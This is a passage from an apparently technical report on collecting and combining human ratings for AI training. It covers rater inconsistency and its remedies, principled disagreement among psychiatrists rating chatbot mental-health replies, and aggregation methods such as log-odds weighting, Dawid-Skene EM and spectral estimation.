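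Standardising was the clearer success. It converted each student's scores to distances from that student's own average, which raised alpha from 0.23 to 0.28 without losing any data. This suggests that some of the disagreement arose only because some students scored more harshly than others.

Five-point ratings were more useful for training. A preference model trained on the 800 rated translations raised the system's BLEU score by 1.1 points, while one trained on pairwise choices raised it by 0.8. The gains were still 1.2 and 0.8 when perfectly consistent computed scores replaced the students' judgements, so consistency does not explain the gap. A likelier reason is that ratings carry more information, since a choice between two bad translations does not show that both are bad.

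Dropping the eight least self-consistent of the sixteen raters raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.51 but left BLEU at 28.1. Averaging may explain why BLEU did not change. If every rater scored every translation, the average scores would have a reliability of about 0.86 with all sixteen raters and about 0.89 with the remaining eight. A developer who already averages many ratings may therefore gain little from removing inconsistent raters.

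Later work has not settled which format is better. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judging aesthetic quality agreed more when they compared pairs. The rank correlation between each expert and the group ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 for single scores. Differences in severity can't explain this gap, because a uniformly harsh rater ranks items in the same order as a lenient one. But the experts also used the scale differently. Some gave a 1 or a 5 to only 10% of items, while others did so for 81%, and a person who uses only the ends of a scale can't separate the items in between. The number of points on the scale also matters. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared several scales and found that AI judges matched people best on one from 0 to 5.

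A developer could reasonably use pairwise comparisons when only the order matters and ratings when the absolute level matters, as it does for safety. Small trials of both methods with the actual raters would cost little.

### Remedies and what they leave

| Remedy | Fault it treats best | Cost | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on shared examples | Different rankings due to unclear instructions | Hours of expert time before the first usable rating | Later drift, and any mistake the trainer teaches |
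| Check questions | Careless or random answers | Paid judgements that add no feedback, plus an answer key | Severity, and errors on harder items |
| Repeated items | Self-contradiction | One extra judgement per repeat | Biases that a rater applies every time |
| Standardised scores | Severity | Almost nothing | Self-contradiction and different rankings |
| Rater-severity model | Severity, when raters see different items | Overlapping assignments and statistical work | Different rankings |
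| Delphi discussion | Different rankings due to oversights | Several rounds of every expert's time | Shared errors, and pressure to conform |
| Adjudication | Individual disputed items | A senior expert's time on each dispute | Errors that the first raters share |

Rater training usually begins with a small set of examples that each rater scores alone. The raters compare their scores with a reference and discuss the differences, and the organisers clarify the instructions. They then repeat the exercise with new examples until agreement passes a level set in advance. But training may achieve little when the categories are vague. The three researchers in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* met to align their criteria before rating, and their average kappa was still 0.39.

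A check question, also called a honeypot or gold question, has a known answer, and the developer mixes it in with the ordinary questions without marking it. Check questions are good at catching people who click at random, since a guesser has less than one chance in a thousand of answering ten two-way questions correctly. They measure skill much less reliably, because a rater who is right 80% of the time could easily score 70% or 90% on twenty of them.

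Easy check questions can also give false reassurance. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), ten people judged whether speakers sounded frustrated or neutral. All ten passed every check question, but on the real clips they got between 54 and 69 out of 100 right, where guessing would give 50, and their kappa was 0.41. They were paying attention, but the frustration was subtle. Harder check questions would test skill better, but the developer would need experts who can agree on the answers, and raters who disagree with those experts for good reasons would fail. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates each rater's reliability from the ratings themselves, without an answer key, so the developer can give better raters more weight when combining votes.

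Developers can check a rater's consistency without an answer key by showing some items again, after enough time for the rater to forget them, and comparing the two judgements. In *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*, coders rated 30 videos and then rated them again two weeks later, because trained observers' ratings can drift within days or weeks. This check doesn't detect biases that a rater applies consistently, such as always preferring the longest answer.

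Standardising subtracts a rater's average score from each of their scores and divides the result by the standard deviation of their scores. The severe pharmacist's 2 and his colleague's 3 then become the same number. This works only if both rated answers of similar quality. If the severe pharmacist got a worse batch, his low scores were correct, and standardising wrongly raises them. Standardising also removes the absolute level of the scores, so a developer can no longer tell whether an average answer is good or dangerous.

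A rater-severity model can handle unequal batches. The usual one is the many-facet Rasch model, from educational testing, which estimates the quality of the work and the strictness of the examiner at the same time. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this version for text summaries that people and AI models scored from 1 to 5 on several qualities:

$$\ln \frac{P_{c+1}}{P_c} = q - s - d - t_c$$

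Here $P_c$ is the probability that a rater gives a summary the score $c$ on one criterion, such as accuracy. On the right, $q$ is the summary's true quality, $s$ is the rater's severity, $d$ is how hard it is to score well on that criterion, and $t_c$ is how hard it is to move up from score $c$ to the next one. Suppose $q - d - t_c = 1$ for the step from 3 to 4. When choosing between 3 and 4, a rater of average severity ($s = 0$) chooses 4 in 73% of cases, while a rater with $s = 1$ does so in 50%. Once the model has estimated each rater's severity, the developer can use $q$ as the corrected score.

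Raters must have some items in common, either directly or through other raters. Otherwise the model can't be used to distinguish a harsh rater from one who rated a batch of poor items. The model also assumes that each rater is equally strict about everything. A pharmacist who is harsh about dosage but lenient about tone violates this assumption, though gaps between predicted and actual scores can reveal the problem.

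Researchers have begun to apply such models to AI feedback. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, used one to correct human ratings of AI summaries. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, fitted several to hate speech ratings from nine AI models. The AI raters differed systematically from people in severity and in how they used the scale. A developer who mixes AI and human scores without correcting for these differences may therefore reward an answer because its rater was lenient.

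Discussion can resolve differences that statistics can't, such as when one pharmacist has noticed a drug interaction that the others missed. But in an open meeting, the most senior or confident person may sway the rest. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, tries to prevent this by keeping the experts anonymous to each other. They first score the items alone and give reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the scores and reasons, without names, and they score again. Panels commonly stop after two or three rounds, when the scores settle or reach an agreed level of consensus.

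Judgements in later rounds are no longer independent, and some members may simply have moved towards the majority, so high agreement at the end is weak evidence that the panel is right. Developers should keep the scores from the opening round to measure agreement and to see which items the experts disputed.

Adjudication is more selective. Two people rate each item, and a senior expert decides only where they differ. Suppose that the two raters are each independently right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and the adjudicator 90%. The raters will differ on 32% of items, and 92.8% of the final answers will be correct, compared with 89.6% for a majority vote among three raters who are each right 80% of the time. The developer pays for an average of 2.32 judgements per item instead of 3, although the expert's judgements cost more. The calculation is probably optimistic, because disputed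 items tend to be harder for the adjudicator too. The adjudicator also never sees the 4% of items on which both raters make the same mistake.

### Sending experts to the disputed items

Developers can look for difficult items before experts see them by having AI models rate every item and checking where the models disagree. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that human raters agreed with each other more when AI ratings clearly separated two responses. It suggests hiring fewer raters for those items and more for items with close AI ratings.

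In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (September 2026), He, Zhou and colleagues used disagreement between AI models to decide where experts should spend their time. Two education experts had spent six months labelling tutors' moves in transcripts of mathematics lessons, using 29 labels and a "none of these" option. Each week they labelled new passages separately, discussed their disagreements until they agreed, and revised their codebook, which defines each label and gives examples.

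The researchers went back to the codebook from the start of this period and had six models from six companies apply it to 6,595 new remarks by tutors. They scored the disagreement on each remark $u$ by

$$D(u) = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of models that chose label $c$ and $n$ is the number of models. The score is 0 if all six agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if all six differ. The researchers used models from different companies because models from the same company tended to give similar labels. Asking a model to imitate different experts also produced little variety.

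They then tried three ways of using the experts' time. In the most successful one, each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained every choice, without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the codebook from their labels and explanations. The researchers tested each codebook by having the six models use it to label 4,032 remarks on which the experts had already reached consensus.

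| Codebook | Accuracy of the AI labels | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 53.4% | – |
| AI rewrites it alone | 53.1% | None |
| Experts edit the AI's rewrite (better version) | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answer the AI's questions (best version) | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts label disputed remarks and explain why | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts revise it over six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours |

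The experts' feedback helped much more when they explained their own decisions than when they checked the AI's proposed edits. Checking edits achieved almost nothing, perhaps because the AI had no way to know which side of a disputed boundary the experts would choose. Their explanations gave it that information.

However, the three hours did not really replace the 300, because the experts had finished the whole project before they tried the faster methods. They estimated that the project took 300 hours, including the time spent producing thousands of labels. Experts new to the material might give worse explanations. The test also measured only how well AI models could use the codebook, which the experts had written for themselves and which may suit people better. The study by He and colleagues covered only one project with two experts.

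The experiment also had no group of randomly chosen remarks, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing disputed ones. The experts' explanations might have helped almost as much on ordinary remarks. On a separate set of 825 remarks, the AI labels became less accurate as the models disagreed more, which is good evidence that disagreement marks difficult items. But models, like people, can also agree on a wrong label, and an expert who sees only disputed items will never find those errors. Giving the experts a random sample of the items on which the models agree would catch some of these errors and show how common they are.

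## When qualified experts disagree on principle

Some disagreements remain after every remedy for inconsistency has been tried, because the experts have the same facts and instructions but different views of what good work is. Official bodies can disagree in this way too. *A Sheaf Model of Contradictions and Disagreements* (2018) gives the example of seven accredited medical bodies whose guidelines on breast cancer screening conflict. Two raters who follow different guidelines could give opposite scores to a chatbot's advice on when to start having mammograms without either making a mistake.

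An error here is a judgement the expert would withdraw after noticing a missed fact or rereading the instructions. A disagreement is principled if each expert understands the other's reasons and still keeps their own score. When experts disagree on principle, collecting more ratings only gives a more precise estimate of how many hold each view.

A disagreement on principle can look identical in the scores to one caused by how the data was displayed. *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) describes a meeting of three sleep technologists who had classified parts of a sleep recording differently. Some of their disputes ended as soon as someone adjusted the display.

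### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether expert ratings of mental health advice are consistent enough to train an AI system. The team, mostly from Stanford University, wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, drinking and ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 of them. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through eight five-point scales together and discussing practice ratings. They then scored all 360 replies on those scales without knowing which model had written them.

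| Scale (5 is best) | ICC, single rater | Alpha | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
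| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight scales had an ICC below 0.40, which is poor by a common convention. Even the average of all three psychiatrists' scores had a reliability of only 0.22 to 0.56. The widest gap, 1.69 points, was on the boundaries scale, which rates how clearly a reply states the AI's limits and says when to seek professional help. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this scale.

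The psychiatrists disagreed marginally more about replies on hallucinations than about those on suicide, although Jafari and colleagues stress that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. Scores typically differed from the three raters' average by 0.60 points for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant, but it amounts to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, with 36 replies on each topic.

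After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Expert A first asked whether a reply could hurt someone, and was satisfied with most replies that could not. Expert B looked for empathy and practical steps, because a person who gets a safe but cold answer may close the chat and never try again. Expert C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Since an AI system can't know these, C wanted it to remind users explicitly that it is an AI and not a professional. A thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

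In one of the messages, a user says he is drinking more, struggles at work with hangovers and has a wife who wants him to cut back. An AI system might reply with sympathy, suggest that he keep a record of his drinks and advise him to see a doctor, but never mention that it is an AI. A would give this reply a 4 for boundaries and C would give it a 2, judging by the standards they described. In the actual ratings, C gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases where A gave a 4.

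The average of their scores is 3, which in the rubric means that the reply has a partial disclaimer but is slightly too directive. This reply has no disclaimer, and it isn't a middling case by either expert's standard. Training on such averages would teach the model C's policy rather than a compromise. If the reply included the reminder that C wants, A's score would stay at 4 and C's might rise to 4, raising the average, so the model would learn to add the reminder. An average favours whichever expert cares most about a feature, so Jafari and colleagues are right to call averaging a policy choice.

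### Whether the disagreement is really principled

Poor agreement alone doesn't show that experts disagree on principle. The evidence for such a disagreement is strongest on boundaries, where C described a definite rule and applied it to almost every reply. But the rubric may have caused some of that disagreement. It gives a 4 to replies that state the AI's role clearly and recommend professional care, and a 2 to replies that have no disclaimer and stray into diagnosis or treatment plans. The reply about drinking meets half of each description, so each expert had to decide which half counted. Asking about disclaimers and overstepping separately would probably have improved agreement on both, though A and C might still have differed on how much a missing reminder matters.

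The negative alpha for boundaries could come from a fixed difference in strictness between the psychiatrists. If A and B gave every reply a 4 and C gave every reply a 2, alpha would be −0.5, although no one had ranked any reply above another. Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low, but the small positive ICC suggests that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in slightly similar orders. Adding 1.69 points to all of C's scores would close the gap with A, but it would also remove C's objection to the missing reminder from the scores.

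The interviews explain the harm scores less well. In the paper's rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C, who gave the highest scores, saw the least potential harm. Jafari and colleagues say that C saw the most, and take this as evidence of a coherent outlook that found the replies both dangerous and inadequate. If high scores meant more harm, all three psychiatrists would have thought the average reply was close to lethal, which is hard to believe. C may instead have had a coherent view that the replies were safe but poor.

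The low ICCs may also partly reflect a narrow spread of quality, since most average scores were between 3.5 and 4.5. Across all topics, a typical score was only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average. Jafari and colleagues don't address this possibility. A narrow spread can't explain the gap on boundaries, though, because it doesn't make two raters' averages differ.

The psychiatrists may also have lacked information. They saw only one message and one reply, and had to guess who had written the message. Expert B told the interviewer, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Two psychiatrists who picture different patients can give different scores even if they agree on how to treat each one. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that missing context more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while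 genuine medical ambiguity had no effect. Jafari and colleagues accept that longer conversations might help, but warn that they could also give experts more to disagree about.

The study also had only one rater for each of the three outlooks, so it can't separate the effect of a school of thought from one person's habits. A and B named the same theoretical orientation, yet A gave the higher score in 46% of comparisons and the lower score in only 16%. No psychiatrist rated any reply twice, so some of the disagreement could come from raters being inconsistent in their own scoring. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge both limits, present their result as proof that such disagreement can happen, and call for replication with other panels.

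The timing of the interviews is a further weakness. The psychiatrists explained their scores after giving them, when interviewers asked, among other things, why their ratings had differed. People can find principles afterwards for choices they made on impulse. Jafari and colleagues recommend that future studies have experts state their outlook before they rate anything. Researchers could then check whether that outlook predicts the scores.

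Jafari and colleagues reject the suggestion that more discussion would have settled matters. They say that the psychiatrists had already trained together, that longer discussion might only have made them conform, and that the suggestion assumes there is a right answer to find. As Expert B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that discussion would have failed. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts separately, then discussed their differences and resolved nearly all of them. Most of their changes went in the same direction, apparently because one of them had missed a contradiction in the text. Two clinicians who scored the severity of stigmatising passages for *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026) also resolved most of their larger differences by talking.

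A better test would let experts reconsider without pressing them to agree. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four people to label whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and to explain each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if the person who chose it no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it.

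Raters stood by 89% of their explanations. Agreement (alpha) was 0.35 at first, 0.50 after the researchers removed explanations that their own writers rejected, and 0.69 when they kept only those that most of the other raters accepted. Some of the disagreement was therefore error, but many items still had more than one label. Removing unpopular explanations is bound to raise agreement, so 0.50 is the more informative figure. The raters were mostly master's students with no professional stake in the labels. The same procedure would suit the psychiatrists well. If A read C's reasons and still rated the reply about drinking 4, and C read A's and still rated it 2, the case that they disagree on principle would be much stronger.

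### Nine experts on business proposals

If experts hold different standards, a developer might train a separate AI judge to imitate each one. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine experts, of whom three were language-technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry. The experts scored patent-based business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They then filled in a questionnaire about their background, their criteria for each quality and their reasons for some of their scores.

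The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and counted how often it gave exactly the expert's score. They compared prompting (with and without examples of the expert's scores), fine-tuning, and model editing, which changes a limited part of what a model has stored. For editing, they also varied how much of the questionnaire they supplied.

| Method | Average match | Range across the nine experts |
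|---|---|---|
| Prompt without expert information | 16% | 2–34% |
| Prompt with scored examples | 27% | 11–44% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's scores | 33% | 22–46% |
| Editing with the expert's background | 29% | 20–39% |
| Editing with background and criteria | 26% | 18–36% |
| Editing with background, criteria and reasoning | 24% | 16–35% |

Adding the experts' stated criteria to their background made the edited model less accurate for seven of the nine, by as much as 13 percentage points, and helped only one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts can't fully put their judgement into words. They also concede that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring and may have been rationalising. The model, at 8 billion parameters, may also have been too small to apply a page of criteria. The much stronger model that He and colleagues used did benefit from experts' explanations, but those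 experts had explained each choice as they made it.

The spread between experts is also hard to interpret. A match of 2% suggests the model was probably giving scores that this expert hardly ever used, so the expert may have used the scale differently rather than held a different view of business. The model did much better on technical validity (36%) than on innovativeness (4%), and Lin and colleagues conclude that qualities are harder to learn when they depend on values or outside knowledge. But market size was the second easiest to learn, even though they describe it as depending on outside knowledge.

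When the experts scored some proposals again three months later, only 37.5% of their scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues don't report the number of scores, and the percentages could come from as few as eight. Still, if experts' scores drift this much, part of any difference between two experts comes from each expert's own inconsistency.

### Where experts agree

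Clinicians can agree well even about how chatbots handle suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians used VERA-MH, a safety test developed by the mental health company Spring Health, to rate 90 conversations between a chatbot and an AI system playing a user. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

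| | Jafari and colleagues | Bentley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What experts saw | One message and one reply | Conversations of up to 20 turns |
| Form | Eight five-point scales | 30 specific items that determine five grades |
| Spread of quality | Mostly high scores | 31% best practice, 34% suboptimal, 24% potentially very harmful, 12% not relevant |
| Checks | One session before rating | Training, then feedback after every 30 conversations |
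| Raters | Three psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks | Six psychologists and therapists at one company |
| A chatbot that doesn't say it is an AI | Each expert decides how much this matters | The rubric makes it suboptimal |
| Alpha | 0.147 overall | 0.77 |

Because so much differed, the comparison can't show which change helped most. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the test, attributes the close match between clinicians and AI judges to narrower questions and a form that leads raters from one question to the next. The wide spread in quality would also raise alpha. Bentley and colleagues, who all work for Spring Health and own part of it, acknowledge that clinicians who share an employer may share its habits.

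The disclosure rule may matter most, because it settles in advance the question that divided A and C. The clinicians' agreement shows that they could apply the rule consistently, but it doesn't show that they would have chosen it. However, when two clinicians disagreed, they most often split between the best grade and the worst, partly because a single item could trigger the worst.

Agreement also varies with the question. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts who rated emotional support from AI systems reached a kappa of 0.80 on how far replies soothed the user, but only 0.40 on endorsement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians working with the company agreed 71% to 77% of the time when they classed responses as desirable or undesirable. If half the responses were desirable, that would be a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54.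 So a developer who sees poor agreement should first try narrower questions, more context and a wider range of answers, and treat any disagreement that remains as possibly principled.

### What to do when the disagreement is real

The simplest choice is to follow one school and say so. A crisis hotline could recruit clinicians whose outlook suits its callers, which Jafari and colleagues consider reasonable for a system with a known purpose. The model then gets a consistent signal, and outsiders can criticise the choice because it is public. But this approach gives up the protection the other schools offered. Strict reminders that the system is an AI may drive away people who have no other support, while looser ones may leave users confused about what they are talking to. A general-purpose chatbot serves both groups and often can't tell them apart.

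Alternatively, the developer can keep a separate score for each school or each quality. This keeps information that averaging loses, and lets the developer change the weights later without new ratings. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026) trained a model on several objectives, and clinicians preferred its responses to the untuned model's on every dimension. That comparison doesn't show that separate scores work better than one combined score. Separate scores also require more raters, because each school needs enough of them to distinguish its shared view from one member's quirks. The developer still needs a rule for combining or choosing between the scores, because the model can give only one reply at a time.

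Training the model to present the alternatives works well for something like breast cancer screening. The model can explain why medical bodies recommend different schedules, and the patient can decide with her doctor. But the answer is longer, and it leaves users with a decision that some don't want or can't make. Someone in a suicidal crisis, for example, needs one clear next step. The method also can't settle a dispute about the form of the reply itself, such as whether it should remind the user that it comes from an AI, because the reply has to either include the reminder or leave it out. Finally, the developer has to be confident that the disagreement is principled, or the model will present an expert's mistake as a respectable alternative.

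Finally, the developer can abstain. Jafari and colleagues propose using disagreement to make the system more cautious or to bring in a human, which makes sense where trained staff are always available. Without them, abstaining may mean a stock refusal, which can feel dismissive to someone in distress and leave them without help. If the developer instead drops contested replies from the training data, the model will lose the most feedback on suicide and psychosis, where the psychiatrists differed most. Leaving only the boundaries scale out of the reward would keep the other seven scores for those replies, but the model would still include or omit the reminder, depending on its earlier training.

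## Combining many judgements into one score

Averaging the psychiatrists' scores amounted to choosing between their standards, although nobody did so deliberately. Every aggregation rule (a procedure for turning several raters' judgements into one score or ranking) involves a similar choice. If a question has a right answer, a developer can use the rule that finds it most often. But when raters want different things, no rule is right in that sense, so the developer has to decide how much each person's wishes count.

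### Weighting votes by reliability

Suppose three people check whether an AI system's answer about a drug interaction is correct. Ann is right about such answers 60% of the time, Ben 80% and Carl 30%. Ann and Carl vote "correct" and Ben votes "wrong", so a majority vote accepts the answer.

Bayes' theorem gives a different result. Assume that the answer was equally likely to be correct or wrong before anyone voted, so the odds start at 1 to 1. Each vote then multiplies the odds by how much likelier that vote is if the answer is correct than if it is wrong. For a rater with reliability $p$, a "correct" vote multiplies the odds by $p/(1-p)$ and a "wrong" vote divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

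$$\ln \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{votes})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_i v_i \,\ln \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

Here $v_i$ is $+1$ if rater $i$ votes "correct" and $-1$ if the rater votes "wrong". The rule adds $\ln(p/(1-p))$, the log-odds (or logit) of $p$, for each "correct" vote and subtracts it for each "wrong" vote.

| Rater | Reliability | Vote | Odds multiplied by | Added to the sum |
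|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.6 | Correct | 1.50 | +0.41 |
| Ben | 0.8 | Wrong | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| Carl | 0.3 | Correct | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| All three | | | 0.16 | −1.83 |

Odds of 0.16 to 1 mean that the answer has only about a 14% chance of being correct.

Carl's vote counts in reverse because he is wrong more often than right. His "correct" vote is exactly as informative as a "wrong" vote from someone who is right 70% of the time. But reversing a vote is risky if the developer has little evidence about the rater. Someone who guesses on ten two-way check questions has a 17% chance of getting three or fewer right, and so of looking like Carl. Ignoring Carl's vote would be safer, and would put the combined estimate at 27%.

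Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no rule makes fewer errors than log-odds weighting if the raters err independently, the developer knows their reliabilities, and both verdicts are equally likely beforehand. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) sets out these conditions. The condition that both verdicts are equally likely is easy to relax. If 90% of the system's answers are correct, the developer adds $\ln 9$, or 2.2, to the sum, and the answer's chance of being correct rises from 14% to 59%. When all raters are equally reliable, their weights are equal, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority vote is the best rule. Wong and Tan use log-odds weights to calculate the reward for their code model.

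In practice the developer has to estimate the reliabilities, and the formula works poorly with small samples. A rater who gets all ten check questions right has an estimated reliability of 1 and therefore an infinite weight, which overrules everyone else. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a simpler weight, the estimated reliability minus one half. This weight is always finite, but it can give one outstanding expert too little influence.

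Correlated errors are harder to deal with. Suppose three pharmacists, each right 80% of the time, all vote that an answer is wrong because they read the same leaflet. The rule multiplies the odds by 4 for each vote, giving a 98% probability that the answer is wrong. If the leaflet alone determined their votes, the three votes are only as much evidence as one, and the probability is 80%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this effect among AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, for example whether it followed from it, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel of $k$ judges is worth is roughly

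$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is that average correlation. For the nine judges it is 2.2, and it could never exceed 2.6 however many similar judges the panel added. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 91% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of their accuracy would have been right almost always. Weighting the judges by accuracy hardly helped, even when Kohli calculated the weights from the correct answers. Across four sets of items, the weighted methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel. Newer models may make different mistakes, but a developer can measure the correlation on a sample of questions with known answers before paying for more judges.

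### Estimating reliability without an answer key

To use the log-odds rule to find the most probable answers, the developer needs to know each rater's reliability, which would be easy to work out if the right answers were already known. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate both together and applied the method to medical records. The method starts with a guess at the answers, estimates the reliabilities from it, uses those to improve the guess, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. This is a case of expectation–maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting models with unknown quantities.

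For example, Dina, Eric and Faye each mark the same 20 answers as correct or wrong. They all agree on ten. On the other ten, Dina is outvoted once, Eric four times and Faye five times. If the majority verdicts are taken as true, Dina is right on 19 of 20, Eric on 16 and Faye on 15. The log-odds rule then gives Dina a weight of 2.94, more than Eric and Faye's combined 2.48. On the one answer where they outvoted her, the weights now imply a 61% chance that she is right.

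The next step estimates the reliabilities again. It counts that answer as 0.61 of a success for Dina and 0.39 of a success for each of the others, and treats the remaining answers the same way.

| | Dina's reliability | Eric's reliability | Faye's reliability | Chance that Dina is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote as the first guess | 95.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% | 61% |
| After one round | 95.6% | 77.1% | 71.4% | 72% |
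| After two rounds | 96.3% | 76.5% | 70.8% | 77% |
| In the end | 100% | 75% | 70% | 100% |

This is the "one-coin" version, which gives each rater a single reliability. The full method estimates a table for each rater, showing how likely they are to give each label to an item in each true category, so it can represent a pharmacist who almost never approves a dangerous answer but often rejects a safe one.

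The last row of the table shows a known weakness of EM, which often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) explain in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*. Twenty answers are too few to conclude that Dina never makes mistakes. Their software avoids this problem by adding the equivalent of about eight imaginary earlier ratings for each true category, 60% of them correct. EM can also settle on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, particularly when it starts from a poor majority vote.

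More seriously, the method can only learn from agreement. If most raters share a belief like the one about ibuprofen and food, it will treat a lone pharmacist who contradicts them as unreliable and give his judgements less weight.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, found a way to estimate relative reliability without starting from a guess. In the simplest case, take the share of answers on which two raters agree and subtract the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, the result should equal $(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1)$. Suppose that over thousands of answers this figure is 0.32 for Dina and Eric, 0.16 for Dina and Faye, and 0.08 for Eric and Faye. Then

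$$(2p_{\text{Dina}}-1)^2 = \frac{0.32 \times 0.16}{0.08} = 0.64$$

so Dina's reliability is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.7 for Eric and 0.6 for Faye.

With a larger crowd, the spectral method finds the weights whose products best reproduce the whole table of pairwise figures. These weights form the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Each rater's weight is proportional to $2p-1$, so a guesser gets a weight of zero. The developer has to assume that most raters do better than chance, because reversing every rater's votes would leave the figures unchanged.

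*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) applied this method to reinforcement learning. Simulated raters compared clips of simulated robots, and the spectral method combined their votes into one label for each pair of clips. Most of the raters had error rates between 15% and 40%. The researchers generated 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 raters. In about 90% of the crowds, the combined labels were more accurate than a majority vote, usually by less than four percentage points. They were nearly always more accurate than the best individual rater. The advantage was largest when raters differed most in reliability.

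To test whether a few points of accuracy mattered, the researchers trained robots on three walking and running tasks using labels from a crowd of 15, for which the spectral labels were about four points more accurate than majority votes. Robots trained on the spectral labels scored higher on all three tasks, and on two they came close to robots trained on perfect labels. With another crowd, for which the two kinds of label were about equally accurate, the difference was small. The researchers ran each method ten times and discarded the best two and worst two runs. All the raters were simulated, and each judged every pair, which would be expensive with real people.

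The weights can also help identify a minority with different preferences. In another experiment, 11 simulated raters wanted a one-legged robot to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the 11 received weights above roughly zero and the 4 received weights below it. Once the robot learned to do both at once, the two groups stopped disagreeing and the weights no longer separated them. With 150 raters split 110 to 40, an automatic clustering method found both groups early in training. Combining each group's votes separately then produced labels with an error rate of about 1% for the minority and zero for the majority.

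A negative weight reverses a rater's votes, which makes sense for Carl but not for people who want the robot to jump. The votes alone don't show whether a rater is judging the shared goal badly or judging a different goal well. Developers who find such a cluster should ask its members what they want before combining their votes with anyone else's. To do that, they need a record of who cast each vote, which public preference datasets usually omit. Crowd-PrefRL changes only the labels, and a preference model still learns from them.

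### What pairwise votes leave out

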